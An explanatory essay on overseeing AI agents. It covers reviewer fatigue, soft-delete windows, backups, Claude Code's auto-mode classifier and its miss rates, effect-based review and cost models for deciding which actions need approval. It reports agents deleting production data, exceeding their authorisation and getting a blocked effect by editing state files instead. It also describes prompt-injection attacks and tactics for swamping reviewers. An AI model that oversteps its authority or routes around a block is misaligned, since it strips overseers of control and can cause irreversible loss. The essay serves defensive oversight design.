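The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". Bainbridge observed that the more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the current situation. Yet they need that skill and knowledge when the system fails and they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents. A user has to pursue their own task while judging tool calls that arrive faster than anyone can read them, so they fall back on quick judgements, such as trusting a fluent explanation. As the agent takes over more of the work, the user gets less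 practice and becomes less able to recognise a bad request.

Suppose an engineer used to drop obsolete tables by hand and knew from experience which services relied on each one. If the engineer then spends a year approving a maintenance agent's deletions instead, much of that knowledge may go out of date, and a new colleague may never acquire it. A week's holiday would restore the engineer's attention, but it wouldn't bring back the lost knowledge.

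Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer counts approvals as success when training a model, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the model may learn to write confident summaries that discourage careful reading. They present this as a risk that follows from how developers use feedback, not as something they have observed.

Much of the evidence comes from older forms of automation, users' own accounts and early studies of tasks such as essay writing. The closest data on agents over several months comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Written comments per review fell by 22% from the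 first tenth of a reviewer's work to the last. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects declined.

Reviewers might approve more because they have stopped looking closely or because they have learned that the code is usually good. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code gives reviewers less to comment on, so earned trust would produce the same pattern. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers didn't measure the code's quality. Approval tracked a reviewer's experience much more closely than the calendar date, which counts against improving agents being the whole explanation. This finding doesn't show whether experienced reviewers had stopped looking closely or had learned when to trust an agent.

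One objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Usage data gives the objection some support. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, although The Decoder describes the increase as slight. Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble,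 which is reasonable for work they can undo but not for a deletion that happens too fast to interrupt.

Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that reading an explanation takes attention, which declines with heavy use, and that an interface can't shorten a shift or change what an employer rewards. The experiments support both sides. Hossain's volunteers approved fewer unsafe actions when they had more information, but the interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* raised confidence without improving accuracy.

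The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make models reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on the ratings of inattentive people could make matters worse. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to abolish oversight, but a weaker one to the narrower proposal that software should handle routine prompts so that people can concentrate on a few important ones. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for properties that need no human judgement.

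### Remedies for inattention

Researchers have tested two remedies, better displays and fewer requests, on people supervising agents. Planting errors, monitoring reviewers, rotating them and requiring written reasons are ideas that come mainly from other fields and have only been proposed for agent approvals.

The argument for sending reviewers fewer requests is that their attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500, where the reviewer can miss a harmful request among hundreds of routine ones. Its results come from a model of reviewer fatigue, not experiments with people. The falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers also suggests that reviewers' attention is limited.

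Yan tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts, and neither improved protection. In one, an automated reviewer allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, compared with 59.6% when they were asked about every action. In the other, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but participants' block rate for actions that exceeded the task was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants asked about every action.

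The rules rarely determined whether an action ran, because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, participants approved 133 when prompted. It is unclear why people approved more after setting rules, and the groups were not fully comparable, since Yan assigned all the later recruits to the version with rules. The result is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will lead to better decisions. But the study took only about 11 minutes, so participants had little fatigue to relieve, and it doesn't test what happens over a working day. A company can also remove prompts without asking users to write rules, such as by confining an agent to a sandbox where its routine commands can do no harm.

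A company could measure how often its own approvers catch dangerous actions by planting errors. The harness occasionally shows an approver a harmful request that it will never run, and records the answer. Anthropic's experiment measured a catch rate for agent approvals this way, but it did not test whether regular tests make approvers more careful, because each tester saw only one planted request. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test should lead to a break, a change of duty or retraining. A few tests give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If an approver catches 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and 20 tests take nearly five months at one a week.

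Tracking how often approvers refuse and how long they take requires less work because the log already contains the data. Mitchell and colleagues draw here on research into medical software, where clinicians grow tired of repeated alerts. Both measures are hard to interpret. Suppose the engineer refused three of the agent's first 200 deletions and none of the next 200. This would happen about one time in 20 even if nothing had changed. The drop could also occur because the agent had improved or because the engineer had become bored.

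Response times can mislead as well. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between code submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments declined, probably because the code waited longer in a queue. A company should therefore measure response time from when the approver opens the request. Approving a production deletion three seconds after opening the request is a bad sign, whatever the average. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to improve their numbers. An approver who knows about the timer can open a request and do something else before approving it.

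Rotation moves people to other work before habit sets in. Yu and colleagues recommend it, along with a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals by one person. They found that individual reviewers approve more as they gain experience, which gives rotation some support, but they didn't test it. At best, rotation restores the performance of a fresh reviewer, which was a catch rate of about 17% in Anthropic's experiment. It also replaces someone who knows the database with someone who may not. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. In this case, the engineer would still drop some tables by hand.

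Asking for a written reason slows the approver down. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking which assumption the approval rests on, or having people record their own view before they see the agent's. The idea comes from research on AI advice. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and two co-authors, which found that making people think before accepting an AI's answer can reduce over-reliance on it. But users may dislike the extra step, and a hurried approver can paste "no longer needed" into a text box every time. A question with a checkable answer would probably work better. If the approver of the "bookings_import" deletion must enter the time of the table's last write, they have to look it up and will see that it was six minutes ago.

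## Delays, undo and automated reviewers

People who approve agents' actions miss many of the dangerous ones, so companies also need controls that work when nobody is reading closely. Undo controls let an action run but keep it reversible for a while. Automated reviewers decide, instead of a person, whether an action may run.

### Railway's 48-hour window

A soft delete takes effect only after a waiting period in which someone can cancel it. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes one for storage volumes. When a user deletes a volume from the dashboard, Railway's software checks that the user is an administrator, schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels, the software restores the volume. Otherwise it erases the data from the disk when the time runs out.

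Until the PocketOS deletion in April 2026, the delay applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost production data through the API, which had no delay. In *Postgress volume lost*, the forum user antjanlaban (2026) describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place. The user deleted one of them through the API, and it was the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent. The user describes making the request personally, so the missing delay was a risk when people used the API as well as when agents did.

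Railway extended the window to the API within days of PocketOS's loss. One reason, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), is that a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent goes on to its next tool call. Under the new rule, the PocketOS agent's request on Friday 24 April would only have scheduled the deletion, and Crane would have had until Sunday to cancel it.

Railway has since made forgotten tokens easier to find. According to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026), a workspace's administrators can now see and revoke any of its tokens, whereas previously only a token's creator could. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, so it might not have appeared among a workspace's tokens.

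A soft delete puts the person "on the loop", since the data is lost if nobody answers Railway's email, but it gives them two days to react instead of a few seconds.

### Other ways to keep an action reversible

| Control | How it works | What it can replace | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | The deletion waits, and someone can cancel it | Approval of each deletion | Nobody cancels in time |
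| Staged changes | The agent prepares changes that take effect only when someone deploys them | Approval of each change, by one review of the whole set | The reviewer skims a long list |
| Separate backups | A copy survives the loss of the original | Approval of changes that a restore can reverse | The copy is old or faulty, or the agent can delete it |
| Version control | Earlier versions of files remain available | Approval of each edit | Nobody saved the work, or the history disappears too |
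| Limits on rate or amount | The software stops the agent at a set number or sum | Approval of small actions | One request does all the damage |

Staged changes are a form of batch approval, but the agent can prepare the whole set without waiting. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own agent stages all destructive operations so the user can review the changes before deploying them.

Several providers now keep backups apart from the data they protect. ScyllaDB, a database company, used to delete a cluster's nightly backups along with the cluster, but now keeps them for a day by default. Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes a change that has the software take a snapshot of a volume before deleting it. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes copies that are stored in a separate vault and survive the loss of the volume. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume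 deletes all its backups, although Abdelwahab says the company now delays that deletion as well.

Restoring a backup can also destroy data, so it should be reversible. Railway loads the backup onto a new volume and keeps the old one. According to Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026), when a user returns a database to an earlier moment, the software creates a separate service and leaves the original unchanged. In the earlier outage example, overwriting the live database with last night's backup was risky enough to justify waking an engineer. An agent that restores the backup next to the live database can do most of the recovery immediately and leave the engineer to decide whether to switch over.

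Limits on rate or amount reduce the damage an agent can do before anyone reacts. In the September 2026 case, the agent's script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, so a limit of 1,000 deletions would have stopped it after about two seconds. The same limit would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent deleted a single volume. Limiting the harm therefore makes more sense than limiting the number of requests. For example, a support agent that can refund at most $500 a day can lose no more than that in refunds before someone reads the log the next morning.

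### How undo changes the level of oversight

Suppose the maintenance agent drops the wrong table once in 1,000 deletions. Losing the table for good would cost $1 million, while cancelling a soft delete costs $2,000 because the service is down for a while. An approver spends $5 worth of time on each request and catches half of the wrong deletions.

| Undo available | Expected loss per deletion | Saving from approval |
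|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $500 |
| Soft delete, with 95% of wrong deletions cancelled in time | $52 | $26 |
| Soft delete, with 99.9% cancelled in time | $3 | $1.50 |

Approval is worth the $5 it costs in the first two cases but not in the third, where a notice and a log are enough. In the second case, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the 1 in 20 wrong deletions that nobody cancels. A company deciding whether undo justifies lighter oversight should therefore ask how likely someone is to notice a mistake in time. In this example, that matters more than how fast the software can restore the data.

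### When undo fails

People quickly notice when a table in daily use goes missing, but one used only for a quarterly report could be gone for weeks before anyone looked for it. A 48-hour window that opens on Friday evening closes on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. Emails help only if someone reads them and acts. In *Deleted data*, the forum user willykleitinho had taken a few months off from small projects, forgot when two volumes were due for deletion, and asked about them a day late, when the data could no longer be recovered.

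A soft delete should therefore make the data unavailable immediately, so that anything that depends on it fails while someone can still restore it. If the table keeps working until the window closes, nobody finds out that the service needs it until the data can no longer be restored.

Errors that corrupt data without deleting it have a different deadline. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent fills a column with wrong values and someone notices ten days later, every daily backup already contains the error. The user must restore a weekly backup from before the mistake, which is 10 to 17 days old and lacks every legitimate change made since. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a more precise method that continuously archives changes, so a user can restore the database to the moment before someone dropped a table.

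Undo also fails if the agent can remove it. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted projects for 30 days, but users can empty it immediately. ScyllaDB's API accepts a backup retention period of zero days. An agent could use either option during an ordinary storage cleanup.

A fixed window prevents this. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a user asks the company to delete an unwanted volume immediately, and its support bot replies that nobody can shorten the 48 hours. Google Cloud lets customers set a minimum retention period during which nobody can delete a backup. The customer keeps unwanted data a little longer, but no agent can delete the backup early. Backup schedules need protection too. Railway's command-line tool can now manage schedules as well as restore databases, so a company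 that gives it to an agent should check whether the agent could turn the backups off.

Finally, nobody can undo effects that have left the company's systems. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested YoloFS, which lets a coding agent run its commands, then shows the agent a summary of the file changes and lets it reverse them. On 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also deleted or overwrote a file, YoloFS reduced the share ending in harm from 71.6% to 35.3%. But on a broader set of 682 tasks that also included leaks and other harms, the share was 21.2% with YoloFS and 19.7% with no protection. That gap is too small to show that YoloFS made things worse, but it clearly didn't help. Wu and colleagues explain that nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it.

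The file-damage tasks also show the weakness of letting the agent decide whether to undo its changes. It undid them in 66 of the 102 runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm.

### How auto mode sorts actions

An automated reviewer can stop an action that nobody could undo afterwards. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers in Anthropic's experiment. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan. It sorts actions into three tiers:

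1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run freely. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any program run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run freely, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

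The tiers make oversight proportional, since harmless actions need no check, reversible ones rely on undo, and only the rest go to a reviewer. A company can add a fourth tier in which a person decides. Anthropic notes that rules requiring Claude Code to refuse an action, or to ask the user first, apply before the classifier checks it. An engineer could use such a rule to require human approval for every production deletion.

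The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. The classifier therefore lacks some facts that a human approver would want. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent supplies a job number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts from the system itself, such as the state of the repository before a Git command that could discard unsaved work.

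When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

### False alarms and missed actions

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

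| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, among 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, among 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some actions that the first stage rightly stopped. Suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier and 20 of them go beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone would stop about 19 of the 20 but also block roughly 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop about 17 and block only 40 harmless ones.

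That tradeoff makes sense for a coding session with hundreds of commands, most of them easy to reverse, but not for an agent that proposes two production deletions a week. At that volume, an 8.5% false-alarm rate would cause only about nine unnecessary interruptions a year. A company building its own reviewer could use the cautious setting for such deletions and send whatever it flags to a person.

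The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

### Recognising danger and judging consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous because it would delete something or overwrite shared history, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared version of the code. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

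A classifier better at spotting danger would still make these mistakes. Whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user meant, which a short instruction may not specify. An engineer who writes "remove obsolete tables" may not have thought about any particular table, so even a perfect reading of the message would not settle whether the agent may drop "bookings_import". Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

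Some actions don't require this judgement. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve "hard denies", such as sending secrets to outside services, whatever the user has said. For actions that are right in one task and wrong in another, the simplest remedy is to ask the user about the exact target. Developers can also test reviewers for this weakness. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does so by presenting the same operation in four contexts with different authorisation.

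These limits help explain why Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission checks, but concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for people who already read every request carefully.

### Tests of auto mode under pressure

The error rate depends heavily on the tasks. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. Among the actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

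More than a third of the 253 actions in the test never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project folder. Auto mode lets such edits through on the assumption that the user can reverse them. But when an expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that records a system's state. The miss rate was highest in cleanup tasks, at 92.9%.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. We can infer little from their figure about ordinary coding sessions, but maintenance instructions are often vague in the same way. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since the April test.

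Tests with deliberate attacks gave mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks for Anthropic, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic acted on the findings. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes an independent test from August in which attacks succeeded in three of five runs in each of two set-ups and in four of five in another.

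Five runs show that the true rate isn't zero, but they are too few to estimate it. The 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and a good result on those scenarios doesn't rule out that an attacker will succeed with a different one.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar reviewer, a separate agent that checks only commands that need to leave a sandbox. Commands inside the sandbox run freely, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. As with human approvers, the approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions get through. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer can make mistakes and that broad permissions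 can remove the sandbox boundary that triggers review.

### Reviewing effects instead of commands

Like a person, a model that reads only the command can miss what a script will do. Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that combines undo with review. For each shell command, Caper saves the state of a sandbox, runs the command there with the network switched off, and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. The changes stay if the model allows the command; otherwise Caper restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason for the block.

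In one test, a user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, which matched the user's request. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

Of the 102 file-damage tasks, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode's own classifier and 6.9% with Caper in its place. Each task also had a harmless version that used the same command. Caper's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of these harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it. The report therefore reduced both missed harm and false alarms, whereas auto mode's second stage reduced one only by increasing the other. Wu and colleagues ran both reviewers on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, so 62.7% may not be auto mode's usual rate on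 such tasks.

Caper can reverse only what happens inside the sandbox. If the maintenance agent's command reached the live production database, the tables would be gone before the reviewer received the report. Caper would need a copy of the database to run against. Wu and colleagues still recommend human review for high-stakes actions.

### When an automated reviewer should step in

A reviewer may recognise that a task is going wrong and still intervene at the wrong moment. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied this in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents running on small models issue refunds, cancel orders, email customers and adjust stock. They collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed and would nearly always fail again if restarted, and gave other models two tasks.

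In the first task, a model was given the whole run and the fact that it had failed, and proposed one replacement action at a step of its choice. In the second, the model followed the run without information about how it would end. Before each irreversible action, it could let the agent proceed or substitute a different action, with at most one substitution per run. Canale and Soulis added 25 runs that were going to succeed, to measure false alarms.

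They scored both tasks the same way. They restored the simulation to the moment before the chosen step, made the replacement and ran the original agent from there five times. Then they did the same with the agent's own action and subtracted that success rate, so that a model got no credit for recoveries the agent would have made anyway. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the replacement and one of five without it, the score is 60 points.

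Thirteen models tried the first task. Their average scores ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 points, with no reliable difference between any two of them. Five models tried the second:

| Model | Score after the failure | Score before irreversible actions | Failing runs in which it intervened | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
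| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

All five reviewers intervened in nearly every failing run, and most left the successful runs alone. They differed mainly in how much their interventions helped. Even with the best reviewer, about half of the failing runs would still have failed.

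GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at explaining failures but the weakest at preventing them, and the 14.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it later named as the mistake. About four-fifths of its interventions made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action, compared with less than half for the other models. The agent could read the document and still make the same mistake after the reviewer had used its only intervention.

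This supports placing the check right before the action it is meant to prevent, when the reviewer has the most information and can still stop it. The limit of one intervention probably exaggerates the disadvantage of acting early, since a reviewer like auto mode can block more than once. For the other three models that did both tasks, the difference between the scores could have been due to chance.

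A company choosing an automated reviewer should test it on live decisions, because a model that explains old logs well may not judge live decisions well. An expensive model may not be necessary. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the top-ranked model, although both wrote more text at each check than the others. The results come from one simulated business in which small models made honest mistakes, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

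The simulation could also take back a refund or an email, which a real company usually can't. For those actions, a diagnosis after the failure helps only with the next run.

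## The argument for matching oversight to authority

Undo controls and automated reviewers reduce the number of actions people have to check, but a company still has to choose which ones a person should see. Under proportional oversight, it chooses by how much harm an action could do. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People can review only a limited number of actions carefully.
2. Their reviews get worse as requests multiply.
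3. Most of the possible loss lies in a few kinds of action.
4. A company can recognise those kinds before the agent acts.

If all four are true, the company should require approval for those few kinds of action and log the rest.

Few people dispute that careful review is scarce. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a code reviewer who rechecks a reliable module and so has less time for a fragile one. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add in *Regulating AI Agents* that oversight can be so burdensome that it cancels an agent's main advantage, its ability to work without people. The falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers supports the premise about growing numbers of requests.

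The evidence that losses are concentrated is less direct. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, of which only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At $5 a review, approving every call would cost about $5 million, and approving only the irreversible ones about $40,000. But Claude judged reversibility with limited information about the customers' systems, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse. The 0.8% is also a share of calls, not of losses, and an irreversible call may do no harm if, for example, it only sends a customer a routine email.

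### A simple model

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and L the loss if it is. Let r be the share of that loss the company can expect to recover afterwards, c the approver's catch rate, and k the cost of one review. Without approval, the expected loss from the action is p × (1 − r) × L. An approver prevents the share c of it, so approval pays when

c × p × (1 − r) × L > k

The figures below are illustrative, and each review costs $5.

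| Action | c | p | r | L | Approval saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.9 | $1,000 | $0.05 |
| Permanent production deletion | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 | $500,000 | $250 |
| The same deletion, with a less attentive approver | 0.136 | 0.001 | 0 | $500,000 | $68 |
| The same deletion, with an undo window | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | $500,000 | $2.50 |
| Query that could leak customer records | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0 | $500,000 | $25 |

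A company that follows the slogan "log reads, approve deletes" would be right to only log the ordinary query, since reviewing it costs a hundred times what it saves. It would also be right to require approval for the permanent deletion, because approval saves more than 13 times its cost even at the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment. But an approver that inattentive still leaves $432 of the $500 expected loss in place, so the database isn't safe.

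With the undo window, requiring approval for the deletion costs twice what it saves, so the company should log the deletion and send a notice instead. Approval costs more than it saves once the company can expect to recover more than 98% of the loss, or more than about 93% with the less attentive approver.

The query that could leak records is the other exception. It is only a tenth as likely to be harmful as the deletion, yet having a person review it first saves five times what the review costs. Removing the sensitive columns from the agent's view of the data may be better, because it reduces the loss from every later query without using the approver's time.

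Practitioners seem to make a similar distinction. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only permissions than other kinds. But 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, while only 23.4% said they would never let it delete anything. Yan's participants wrote 16 rules that banned a kind of action outright, ten of which concerned private information. Claude's ratings in Anthropic's sample also fit this pattern. On a ten-point risk scale, it rated retrieving patients' medical records 4.4 on average and deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6.

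The formula leaves out some drawbacks of review. If an agent has to wait for approval during an outage, k should include the cost of the delay, which may be thousands of dollars. Approvers can also introduce mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for checking data that software extracts from documents, and it counts the errors that remain after review. Counting them matters if approvers can edit an agent's command as well as refuse it. In the permanent deletion example, approval prevents one harmful deletion in every 2,000 requests. If the approver's edits cause equally serious harm more often than that, approval does more harm than good even if it costs nothing.

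### How trivial requests weaken approval

So far we have assumed that the catch rate doesn't depend on how many requests the approver receives. Suppose an agent proposes 12 permanent deletions and 300 ordinary queries a day. If the approver sees only the deletions and catches half of the harmful ones, approval saves $3,000 a day and costs $60. Suppose the company then requires approval for the queries too, and the catch rate falls from 50% to 20%, a smaller proportional drop than the one among Anthropic's testers.

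Reviewing deletions now saves only $1,200. The company has lost $1,800 of protection against bad deletions and gained $6 of protection against bad queries. Its review costs have risen to $1,560, so it would be better off requiring no approvals. Even if the approver skimmed the queries so quickly that reviewing them cost nothing, the company would be worse off than if it required approval only for deletions.

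*Oversight Has a Capacity* examines the same effect by simulating reviewer fatigue. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer could handle 25 requests reliably, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if every action needed approval, compared with 42% at the best setting.

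The best setting still sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, but about two-thirds of the 125 test actions needed someone to approve or block them. The simulation therefore supports leaving out harmless requests, but not leaving out dangerous ones to keep the queue short.

An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the system sent most routine actions for approval, this attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the system sent only about a quarter of routine actions, the attack failed until the attacker added roughly 100 harmless actions.

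A company can avoid overloading its reviewers by limiting how many approval requests each one receives. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. When requests exceed that limit, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers.

### When nobody knows the risk

The formula needs a value for p, and companies rarely have one. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) present a similar cost model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and concede that nobody has estimated its parameters for a working agent.

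But a company doesn't need the exact value. It only needs to judge whether p is above or below the point at which approval starts to pay:

| Action | Approval pays if harm is more frequent than | Frequency assumed above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Permanent production deletion | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deletion with an undo window | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Query that could leak customer records | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

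An engineer may not know whether the agent picks the wrong table once in 500 deletions or once in 5,000, but requiring approval for permanent deletions is worthwhile at either rate. Similarly, the ordinary query needs only a log unless one query in ten does harm. The uncertainty matters for the other two actions, where the assumed error rate is within a factor of five of the rate at which approval becomes worthwhile. For these, improving the undo window or restricting the data may be easier than measuring a rare error.

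A low error rate in ordinary use also doesn't apply when someone attacks the agent. If an email contains instructions that the agent will follow, the next query may be almost certain to leak data. A company should therefore estimate p separately for agents that read untrusted content, or keep those agents away from sensitive data.

### Small losses and repeated mistakes

An action may be too minor to review on its own but still do serious damage when repeated. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that can place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. Text on one seller's web page tricks it into treating a rival's quotes as unavailable, and it pays 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. If every order were the maximum size, the agent would waste about 8,300 rupees on each, or about 333,000 in total. Someone who considered only a single order might reasonably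 have decided that a log was enough.

Their cost model allows for errors that spread. Let a be the share of actions that run without review, h the expected harm from one such action before any spreading, and β the strength of the spreading. The average cost per action is then

k × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

If errors don't spread, β is zero, and the cheapest policy is to review everything when h exceeds the review cost, k, and nothing when it doesn't. If errors do spread and h is less than k, the best share to leave unreviewed is (k − h) / (2βh), up to a maximum of 1. With β at 1.5, the company should leave about 78% of actions unreviewed when h is 30% of k, but only about 8% when h is 80% of k.

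This is a serious challenge to only logging every low-stakes action, although the model favors review too strongly because it assumes that reviewed actions never do harm and reviewers never tire. Review also does not have to happen before each action. Reading a sample of the log is a good way to find repeated errors, and a weekly check would have stopped the purchasing agent after about ten bad orders. The company should therefore apply the formula to the total an agent could lose before somebody checks the log. It can reduce that total by capping the agent's spending or checking the log more often.

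Sequences of different actions are harder to deal with. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a series of individually permitted actions can bypass a control, and suggests using a model to judge such cases. But if that model wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 false alarms, which would cost $50,000 to review at $5 each. Limits on where data can go are cheaper and work regardless of the order of the steps, but they cover only the sequences somebody anticipated.

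### The same action in different settings

Approval rules usually refer to kinds of action, such as "delete" or "send", but the same kind of action can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another. Anthropic gives the example of uploading code, which is routine if the repository is private to the team and a leak if it is public. In an incident inside the company, Claude was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control, and a rule about "granting access" would have covered both.

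Yan tested how well a language model could classify 120 tools from their names, descriptions and inputs. When Yan simulated rules that each banned one kind of action, the model missed 14% of the tools that should have been stopped. Sending its least confident answers to the user reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate for ordinary ones is probably lower.

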